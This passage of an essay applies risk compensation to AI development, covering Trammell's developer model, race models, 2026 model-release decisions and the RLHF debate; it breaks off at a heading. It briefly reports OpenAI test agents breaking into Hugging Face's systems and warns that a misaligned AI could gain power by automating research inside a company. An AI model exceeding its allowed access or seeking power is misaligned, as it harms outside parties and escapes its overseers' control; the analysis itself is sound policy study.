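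This is much better evidence than the stories about lamps and radar, but it does not prove that loan trading caused the extra risk-taking. The banks that learned to trade loans may already have wanted to lend more to businesses. The result fits an economic theory from 1993, which predicted that banks would manage risk in order to hold less capital and make more risky loans. Under that theory, a bank that could not expand would have less reason to pay for safety improvements.

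The bank's own accounts may also miss some of the danger, because selling a loan passes its risk to the buyer. Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2018) found that when US banks were short of capital, they kept fewer loans and less regulated lenders took on more. During the 2008 crisis, loans held by lenders with unstable funding were sold more heavily, and their prices swung more. Businesses gained from the extra credit, but the losses could fall on someone outside the bank.

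### Commercial aviation

Airlines also used safer technology to expand, but total deaths fell. They carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that the risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Passenger numbers rose about fourteenfold while the risk per boarding fell about 39-fold, which implies that yearly deaths fell by more than half.

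The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. In 1972, when far fewer people flew, more than 2,000 died. A single crash can still double a year's total. In June 2025 an Air India crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board.

An airline gains little by flying recklessly. Jets already cruise close to the speed at which air resistance rises sharply, so going faster burns a lot of fuel to save a few minutes, and skipping a checklist saves even less time. A crash kills the pilots along with the passengers, destroys an aircraft that may be worth more than $100 million, and frightens away customers.

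When taking more risk would be profitable, regulators decide how much of a safety gain airlines may use. Twin-engine jets once had to stay within 60 minutes of an airport in case an engine failed. As engines became more reliable, US regulators extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988, which let airlines replace three- and four-engine jets on many ocean routes. Regulators also halved the required vertical distance between planes at cruising height, from 2,000 feet to 1,000, once altimeters were accurate enough. In both cases airlines turned safety into output, but only after showing that the equipment was reliable enough.

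Aircraft manufacturers can gain more than airlines from skimping on safety. Boeing wanted pilots to switch to its 737 MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required the training. The company played down a new control system that could automatically push the plane's nose down, and the system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the plane worldwide in March 2019, after the second crash. The United States let it carry passengers again only after Boeing had changed the system and pilots had trained in a simulator.

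## A model of one AI developer deciding how far to push

Racing drivers lost more of their safety gains to riskier driving than commuters did, and airlines reduced deaths even as they flew far more people. In *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell suggested that such differences depend largely on how much people could still gain if they ignored safety. His model has one AI developer and one possible disaster. In the model's simplest form, more safety work makes the disaster more likely.

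### The developer's choice

In the model, an AI system either causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, as soon as the developer releases it, or turns out to be safe. The chance of survival depends on capability and deployment (C) and safety work (S):

P = e^(−C/S)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Survival is certain when C is zero. Otherwise, its probability depends only on the ratio of C to S, so doubling both leaves the danger unchanged. One reader objected that some useful AI poses no threat of extinction. Trammell answered that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that carries no such risk.

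The catastrophe counts as a payoff of zero. If all goes well, the developer's payoff is C + k, where k is how much better life without the risky AI is than the catastrophe. One unit of C means whatever increase in capability or deployment is worth one unit of payoff to the developer. Its expected payoff is therefore:

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

When the developer raises C slightly, the payoff from success grows at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k), while the chance of survival shrinks at a proportional rate of 1/S. Going further is worthwhile as long as the first rate is larger. The two are equal when C + k = S, so the developer's best choice is:

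C = S − k

Calculus gives the same answer. The slope of the expected payoff is e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S], which is positive when C is below S − k and negative when C is above it. If S is smaller than k, even a small release lowers the expected payoff, so the developer chooses C = 0. Otherwise, substituting C = S − k into the first formula gives a survival chance of e^(k/S − 1).

Suppose k = 1. With S = 2, the developer chooses C = 1 and survival is 61%. With S = 4, it chooses C = 3 and survival falls to 47%. With S = 10, it chooses C = 9 and survival falls to 41%. Further safety work lowers survival towards 37%.

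If the developer had kept C at 1 when S rose from 2 to 4, the risk of catastrophe would have fallen from 39% to 22%. Instead it rises to 53%, an offset of about 178%. The developer's choice still makes sense by its own standards, because its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9. It accepts a lower chance of survival in return for a better outcome if the system works.

The result depends on k. If the developer thinks life without AI is no better than the catastrophe, k is zero and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. This is the 100% offset that Wilde's risk homeostasis predicts, although this developer has no target level of risk in mind. If k is −1, the developer considers life without AI even worse than the catastrophe, and the chance of survival rises from 22% at S = 2 to 33% at S = 10. Trammell thought a positive k was more typical, in which case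 safety work lowers the chance of survival.

### A price cut on capability

Trammell explained the result by describing a government that wants people to eat more carrots and pays for better ways of growing them. Carrots become cheaper and shoppers buy more of them, but shoppers may buy more potatoes, fewer, or the same number. Capability corresponds to the carrots and survival to the potatoes. Doubling S from 2 to 4 lets the developer double C from 1 to 2 and keep the same 61% chance of survival, as if the price of capability had halved.

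With k = 1, the developer raises C beyond 2, to 3. When S doubles, C + k must also double, from 2 to 4, and since k stays at 1, C must triple from 1 to 3. A developer that values life without AI therefore offsets more of a safety improvement, because it starts out more cautious and has more restraint to give up.

These results also depend on how the danger grows with capability. If the chance of survival is 1 − C²/S and k is zero, the developer chooses a C that keeps that chance at two-thirds whatever the value of S, which is again a complete offset. Trammell wrote that his results also hold if the chance of survival is S/(C + S). But under that formula, once S exceeds k, the expected payoff keeps rising with C however small the chance of survival becomes, so the developer has no best stopping point.

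Nobody knows which formula fits AI. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. The percentages in Trammell's model therefore illustrate its logic and are not forecasts.

### When capability reaches a limit

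So far the developer could always gain more by raising C. Trammell considered this unrealistic because more capability and wider deployment also cost more, so at some point a company would stop raising C even if safety were no concern. The table shows what happens if that point is C = 3, again with k = 1.

| S | C with no limit | Survival with no limit | C with a limit of 3 | Survival with a limit of 3 |
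|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With a limit on capability, survival follows a U shape as safety work increases. With little safety work, AI is so dangerous that the developer releases nothing. More safety work makes release worthwhile, and survival falls. Once the developer reaches the limit, it has no more capability to release, so further safety work only raises survival.

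Aviation fits this pattern. Trammell argued that if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them and fewer people would die in crashes. Once aircraft were safe enough for mass travel, airlines were close to the limit, so further improvements mostly made flights safer. Heroin may still be on the falling side of the U. It kills fewer people than alcohol, but Trammell thought that if it were as safe as alcohol, it would eventually become more popular and kill more people than alcohol does now.

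In this model, the developer offsets safety gains only when fear of a catastrophe is holding it back. Between S = 1 and S = 4, that fear is the only reason it keeps C below 3, so it raises C with each safety gain. Above S = 4, it already acts as it would if there were no danger, so further safety gains are not offset. Trammell doubted that offsetting would stop so abruptly in practice and expected at least a little to remain at any level of safety.

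The offset also depends on the size of the improvement. Raising S from 2 to 4 produces an offset of 178%, and raising it from 4 to 10 produces none. Going straight from 2 to 10 produces an offset of about 55%, so a large improvement can reduce the danger even when a smaller one would have increased it.

How much risk is worth taking also depends on how quickly the benefits level off. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk a planner acting for society would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. The planner accepts a substantial risk if the value of extra consumption can grow without limit, but almost none if stronger risk aversion makes that value level off. A company may accept more risk than the planner would if other people bear much of the harm.

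### Misjudged safety and slow responses

The developer may be wrong about how safe its system is. Suppose it always believes S is twice its true value. It then chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival is 22% at S = 2 and 17% at S = 4. This overconfidence makes the system much more dangerous, but it does not change whether safety work raises or lowers the risk.

Whether survival rises or falls can also depend on whether the developer misjudges the improvement. If S rises from 4 to 16 but the developer perceives a rise from 2 to 4, the developer raises C from 1 to 3 and survival rises from 78% to 83%. If S rises only from 2 to 4 but the developer perceives a rise from 4 to 16, the developer raises C from 3 to 15 and survival falls from 22% to 2%. One of Trammell's readers concluded that people should publicize cases where a safety measure has achieved less than is commonly believed.

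Another reader questioned whether developers and safety researchers want different things. Both groups include many people who expect enormous benefits from safe AI and would accept some risk to get them, so they may disagree mainly about the size of the risk. Trammell still thought preferences differed, for example in how much people care about future generations, but he agreed that beliefs might matter more. He thought this changed the analysis mainly when the two sides disagree about how much additional safety work helps.

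The distinction affects what a safety researcher should do. A researcher who shares the developer's preferences and beliefs would choose the same C and welcome the safety work, even though survival falls. If the two differ only in their beliefs, good evidence about the danger could change the developer's mind. Such evidence would be much less likely to persuade a developer that already agrees about the danger but wants the benefits more.

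The result also depends on the model's assumption that outsiders do the safety work first and the developer then chooses C. If the developer had to choose C first and could not change it later, the whole safety gain would remain. Trammell expected reality to fall between these cases, because companies take time to build and release more capable systems. The world is safer during that delay, but a researcher who sees no response within a month may wrongly conclude that there will be none.

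### Which safety work is offset least

Trammell recommended that people who only want to maximize the chance of survival choose safety work that developers will be slow to respond to. He also preferred work that makes moderately capable systems safer without doing the same for more capable ones. Suppose a company is about to release one model and is holding back a stronger one. A safeguard that works only on the weaker model reduces risk without giving the company a reason to release the stronger one. But companies may already be working on safeguards for models they are about to sell, so outside help with those safeguards is more likely to crowd out their own efforts.

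Developers also compensate less for safety work they underrate, though Trammell pointed out that keeping a safety method secret is rarely practical because a company has to know about it to use it. He gave training on human feedback, a well-known method, as a possible example of risk compensation, since it may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

He also suggested ways of reducing risk that don't lead developers to increase capability. Tests can show a developer that its system is more dangerous than it thought, which gives it a reason to lower C. Governments can require more safety work while capping C. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) supports a flexible version of the cap. It models a dangerous technology that nobody can undo, and finds that a limit that regulators adjust as they learn more works well regardless of the firm's preferences or how the firm learns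 about the danger. The paper does not argue that AI needs such a limit yet.

A cap on risk would have a different effect from a cap on capability. In Gan's model, a regulator can limit the monthly chance of catastrophe, and a company that reaches the limit slows down just enough to comply. A better safeguard would let that company speed up until it reached the limit again, cancelling the whole reduction in monthly risk. Gan also considers rules that fix how the company divides its computing power. Under those rules, more productive safety research lowers the risk instead of bringing the next model forward.

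### Are developers holding back?

The main objection in the comments on Trammell's post was that AI developers were not restraining themselves much, so safety work had little restraint to loosen. The reader who raised it thought developers might go ahead at nearly full speed until they either succeeded or caused a catastrophe, in which case safety work would simply help. Even if developers were more cautious, the reader added, safety research could help companies agree on how large the risks were, so that no single optimist pressed ahead.

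Trammell largely agreed about 2024. He thought safety concerns were not yet keeping C far below the level developers would otherwise choose, and he said he did not know whether risk compensation was important for AI. But he thought there was a good chance this would change once developers could build systems with enormous benefits and serious risks.

A much clearer public sign of such restraint came in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Instead, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that this was the first time the company had published a system card without releasing the model generally, and that its own safety policy did not require the decision.

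On 2 June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, saying its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". These safeguards detect requests about subjects such as hacking and pass them to a weaker model.

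This is close to the model's prediction that a company will hold back a product it wants to sell, then release a version of it when safeguards improve. One difference is that Anthropic did the safety work itself to allow a wider release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company developed the Fable models to make Mythos-level capabilities more broadly available.

Nobody has measured whether the release raised or lowered total harm. Fable 5 made no progress on hacking tasks in Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts to evade the safeguards. Outside testers in a bug bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. But adding the same safeguards to a model used only by vetted defenders would probably have prevented little harm, so the safety gain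 as defined here was probably small. Even modest harm from public use could therefore push the offset above 100%. The release could still have been a good decision in that case, since the public also gained a very useful model.

Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the government lifted the controls after a government body reviewed the safeguards, including a new filter. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. These were outside caps on C, and such a cap prevents offsetting only if it stays in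 place when S rises. The government lifted the cap on Anthropic's models when a safeguard improved, so the cap did not stop the company from turning a safety gain into wider access.

OpenAI also held back on training that summer. During a test, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, a longer hold on its largest planned training run, and new monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. The role of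 the Hugging Face incident also fits Reason's account, in which an accident frightens managers into strengthening protection.

OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August and released Astra in early September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so its help with the requests it did not refuse could do more damage.

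The delays were short. The public waited about nine weeks for a Mythos-class model, and OpenAI held back parts of Astra for several weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) still described the companies as racing towards superintelligence with their "foot on the gas". Anthropic had also restricted its own staff much less than the public, and they began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a misaligned AI could gain a dangerous amount of power by automating AI research inside a company well before the public gets access, a danger that holding back sales does nothing to prevent.

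Trammell's forecast has therefore started to come true, at least for hacking abilities. The strength of the restraint is harder to judge, because a short delay could mean either that companies were barely holding back or that safeguards arrived quickly. A better test would be a capability for which nobody finds a good safeguard for a year or more.

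## Models of rival AI developers sharing one catastrophic risk

Unlike Trammell's lone developer, a developer with rivals cannot remove the danger by releasing nothing. Suppose two companies each have a model with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin both companies. If both release, the risk is 19%. If one holds back, the risk falls only to 10%, and its rival gets the whole market.

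Unlike drivers, AI developers compete for a prize that a rival may win if they slow down, and one developer's accident could be catastrophic for everyone. Economists and political scientists have therefore built separate models of this situation. Some of these models predict that competition will cancel out a safety gain, while others predict that most of the gain will remain.

### A safety breakthrough that rivals spend

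In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled AI companies as trading off safety against performance. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version with Trager, explains the model with a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company can build a system with the same performance and less risk. But competition pushes the company to accept some of the old risk in return for higher performance, so the systems that companies sell may be just as dangerous as before.

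As in Trammell's model with a limit on capability, whether a safety gain lowers the risk depends on its size. Companies can use all of a small gain to increase performance, but a large one takes them to the performance boundary, where more performance becomes prohibitively expensive, and the rest of the gain lowers the risk.

Risk can still fall if a breakthrough works only on less capable systems, the kind of safety work that Trammell preferred. It can also fall if only the leading company becomes safer, or if a lagging company gets help while the leader is already at the boundary. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement might encourage research that moves the boundary. Modeling Cooperation expected some risk compensation in that case, though less than when companies are far from the boundary.

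A breakthrough can even raise the total risk in this model, but only if it makes systems safer at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation thought this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Trammell was less reassuring, partly because his formula assumes the first condition.

### When a safer technology raises the risk

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), three of the same researchers, found that backfiring was a more serious possibility between governments. They modelled two states racing to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state learns about the technology in steps and can use it without danger from the third step. Before that, it can wait, use a modest version it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The first state to succeed wins. A disaster hurts both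 states more than losing would, and the model's "enmity" is how bad losing is compared with a disaster.

In one of their examples, one state is a step ahead and losing is 30% as bad as a disaster. The table's first two columns show how the states respond as the most powerful version becomes safer. The third column shows the overall risk that the example's settings imply.

| Chance of disaster each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
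|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and use the modest version if the laggard catches up | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the modest version, and both use the most powerful one if the laggard catches up | 9% |
| 16% | Both use their most powerful version immediately | 17% |
| 8% | Both use their most powerful version immediately | 9% |

Cutting the danger of each use from 18% to 16% nearly doubles the overall risk, because both states stop holding back. Further improvements make the race safer, since neither state can hold back any less. But the danger of each use has to fall to about 8% before the race is as safe as it was at 18%.

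Stafford and colleagues proved that this reversal can happen between evenly matched states if the modest version is moderately effective and safe enough. Where several outcomes were possible, they looked at the one with the least risk. The reversal is more likely when enmity is low, since bitter enemies may already be using their most powerful technology. It also occurs with more than two states and when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it.

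They suggested that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until they are good enough to reduce the risk substantially. The model is about military and political rivals, so applying this advice to companies takes some care. But a company that finishes second may still have a good business. This resembles low enmity, the condition under which small safety gains are most likely to backfire.

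### More rivals, and promises to slow down

The number of competitors may also matter. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of finishing first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread across more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

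With enough competitors, firms keep racing even when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. A firm that drops out would still be exposed to a catastrophe caused by someone else, so it may as well try to win. Dziuda and her co-authors think this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it, according to the public policy school where two of them work (UChicago Harris, 2026).

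Each firm hurries partly to keep up with the others, so if one firm makes a believable promise to slow down and spend more on safety, its rivals have less reason to hurry. This makes the race safer and may leave every firm better off. The promise has to be binding, because a firm that only announces it will slow down could still gain by speeding up again.

### A safety threshold that firms can follow

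In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two profit-seeking AI firms would slow development without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses a development speed between zero and one at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's readiness, rises at a fixed rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed.

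There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes if it hasn't yet, may rise as the firm moves further above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because the existing system stays dangerous until the threshold rises to the firm's level.

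Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. They can race, which means always developing at top speed, or pace. For two equally capable firms at the threshold, pacing means advancing at speed g, the rate at which safety improves.

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − g, so if both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this, the extra growth is worth the danger, and any agreement to pace will break down. A firm that slows down alone loses more growth, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. If the hazard is higher than (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a firm with a lead would rather wait at the threshold for a while than keep racing, even against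 a rival that never slows down.

Between these two cutoffs, either pattern can last. Both firms would earn more by pacing, but if each expects the other to race, neither gains by slowing down alone. (The hazard in these comparisons is an average that allows for the danger rising as firms race further ahead.)

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1, as in Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a constant hazard of 0.3 above the threshold.

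| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Stable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Pacing |

In this model, faster safety progress favours pacing because a firm that follows the threshold gives up less growth when the threshold rises quickly. Faster progress can also make racing less dangerous, which works against pacing, but Fudenberg and Koh proved that the reduction in lost growth matters at least as much. Racing can still be stable even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop, if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as development moves past the threshold.

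Under pacing, the firms convert every unit of safety progress into capability. An observer would see a more capable system after each advance in safety, as risk compensation predicts, yet the risk is zero both before and after the advance. Firms can therefore convert a safety gain into capability without raising the risk, so some measure of harm is needed to tell whether bolder releases that follow better safeguards have raised it.

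This reassuring result depends on the firms knowing where the threshold is. If both firms overestimated it by one unit, they would stay one unit above the true threshold and face a constant hazard. A sudden advance in safety would lower that hazard, but the firms would then move up by the same amount and return it to its earlier level. The offset would be 100%, as in Wilde's homeostasis, even though both firms thought they were taking no risk.

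Secrecy makes pacing harder too. If a firm can develop privately for some time before its rival sees the results, it can build a lead that the rival's later response won't erase. For intermediate levels of risk, Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. They suggested that outside evaluators with access to unreleased systems could shorten the delay.

### How much of the racing comes from the prize?

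A lab may race because it is impatient, because slowing down alone does little for safety, or because it wants to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies these motives in a model of three labs. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. Gan assumed that at full speed the labs would use 50% of their computing power this way, reach the end of the period in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. The last two figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

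If the labs instead followed the common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. The results differ because a racing lab requires a larger safety gain before it accepts a month's delay. Gan measured this gain as the reduction in accumulated hazard if every lab took a month longer. Labs following the common rule accept another month for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points, which is enough to make up for getting their payoff a month later, while a racing lab requires 8.3 points.

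Of those 8.3 points, 0.25 comes from the same impatience. Another 0.50 arises because a lab that delays alone makes only itself safer, which provides a third as much protection as a delay by all three labs. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership, since a lab that slows down alone is less likely to win.

The last figure is what the other two motives leave unexplained, not a measurement, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would spend the assumed 50%. The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule. If each lab first took full account of the danger it added, the risk would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would then close the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares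 is 65%. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, so the contest is not always the larger cause.

Gan was also less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about what one careful firm can achieve. In Gan's model, if one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. When the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps, a little restraint by one lab can make its rivals speed up.

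Gan's calculations also give an offset fraction for AI developers. If safety research became 25% more productive and nobody changed speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. This response offsets about 26% of the safety gain, and larger improvements in productivity give offsets between 29% and 34%. These figures are close to the estimates for NASCAR drivers, but the similarity may be a coincidence because Gan's numbers depend on an invented scenario.

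A safety improvement can also make the labs more careful. When safety research is a quarter less productive than in the main case, the labs race as fast as the model allows and the risk is 89%. Restoring the lost productivity would cut the risk to about 81% if the labs kept racing at that speed. But they also slow down, so the risk falls to 75%, an offset of about −84%. In this model, delay reduces risk by giving safety researchers time to learn, so the labs have little reason to wait when researchers learn very slowly.

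### Where the models disagree

The models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Gan, like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, generally found that they do. But Polborn, one of the same economists, found in a solo paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), that a race between two rivals can be the most dangerous when winning is worth little compared with surviving.

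The difference comes mainly from how the developers' risks combine. In Polborn's model, the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone, so a developer that goes further than the rest bears the whole increase in danger. The reward for doing so shrinks as the number of developers grows. If the chance of winning is proportional to strength, a developer that becomes 10% stronger than equal rivals gains about 2.4 percentage points against one rival but only 0.9 against nine. In Gan's main calculation, each lab supplies an equal share of the total danger, so adding labs makes each lab's own speed seem less dangerous. When Gan instead gave each lab a fixed amount of danger, adding labs no longer always made each one race harder, although total risk still rose in the cases he calculated. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assumed that adding firms divides the same resources among more of them.

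The results also depend on how quickly danger grows with performance. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines the effect of cheaper computing power, which firms can use for both safety and performance. In its main example with two equal rivals, cheaper computing makes disaster more likely if a 1% rise in performance lowers safety by more than 1%, and less likely if it lowers safety by less. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may release AI prematurely to get ahead, but may also wait so that they can learn from a rival's experiments.

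For risk compensation, the most important difference between these models is what developers can do with a safety gain. Gan's labs all finish at the same level of capability, so they can only use the gain to get there sooner, and most of the gain remains. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can increase capability without limit, but they face no risk while they stay below the threshold. In Trammell's model and the tradeoff model of Trager and his colleagues, developers can use the gain to increase capability, and every increase adds danger, so they may offset the whole gain. Real AI companies have no agreed level of capability at which to stop, and nobody knows how to locate a threshold below which the risk is zero. On this point, the two more pessimistic models look closer to reality, provided that companies are holding back.

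## Training on human feedback: a safety technique that was also a better product

Trammell gives training on human feedback as a possible example of risk compensation. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots much more useful, so a company that released more after adopting it could have been responding to either improvement.

### How the method works

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, which doesn't teach it to do what users ask. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) gives an example from Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on the problem. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if continuing a random web page. After training on human feedback, the model answered that people went to the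 Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained this version, called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, GPT-3 produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to produce higher-scoring answers. The last step is a form of reinforcement learning, so researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the reward model scores the new answers, people don't have to rate each one.

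Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he explains that he thought the simplest plausible way to get AI systems to do what people want was to have people judge the systems' actions and train on those judgements. He expected problems, since people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a system might behave well only until it could do serious damage. But he thought researchers needed a working basic version before they could study such failures or build something better.

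The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarizing a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased.

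Some of these gains matter for both safety and sales. An invented fact in a summary can hurt someone who relies on it, and makes the summary less useful. But people may prefer an answer simply because it is clearer, and a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better. So although the 85% figure is good evidence that the product improved, it is only weak evidence that the model does less harm.

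### Did OpenAI release more because it felt safer?

In January 2022 OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default in its API, the service that lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI said it was applying its alignment research (research on getting AI to do what people intend) to its product for the first time. It trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way and released it free to the public that November.

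If this was risk compensation, OpenAI released more because it thought its models had become less likely to cause harm. The alternative is that human feedback turned a text predictor into something people wanted to use, and OpenAI would have released it even if its view of the danger had not changed.

Total harm could rise in either case, because more people would use the system. The difference would show up with other safeguards, such as a filter that does nothing for customers. If companies respond to lower risk, adding the filter will also lead to wider release, but if they respond mainly to usefulness, they will keep most of its safety gain.

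A press report republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center (2023) supports the product explanation. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a chatbot that used the same underlying technology but wasn't trained on human feedback. Only ChatGPT became a worldwide sensation. The two products differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training contributed to ChatGPT's success. But Meta's release does show that a large company was willing to put out a chatbot without that training.

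### Christiano and his critics

After ChatGPT's success, some people who worried about AI risk argued that research on human feedback had done more harm than good, because it made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that the method was not yet very important to companies' profits, since training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want, because people would underestimate what the models could do, and progress would be more abrupt when they found out. His "wild" guess was that his work on human feedback and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

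A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT, which he thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its training on human feedback. He estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant, that anyone could easily try it, and that the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

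Christiano and the reader disagreed less than it first seemed. The reader put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks, while the reader estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both delay estimates are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole, so the effect of human feedback alone would be smaller.

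Another reader argued that Christiano's work made no difference if companies would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by speeding up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing safety research sooner is valuable in itself, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply, but developing the method sooner also meant companies had a better product sooner.

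Most of this argument was about usefulness, which can lead to danger without risk compensation. But the critic also said that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been stopping them from saying controversial things. If a company is holding back a chatbot because it fears what the chatbot might say, a training method that makes it better behaved can lead the company to release it. That would be risk compensation, even if the company is mainly worried about its own reputation.

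### Separating safety from usefulness

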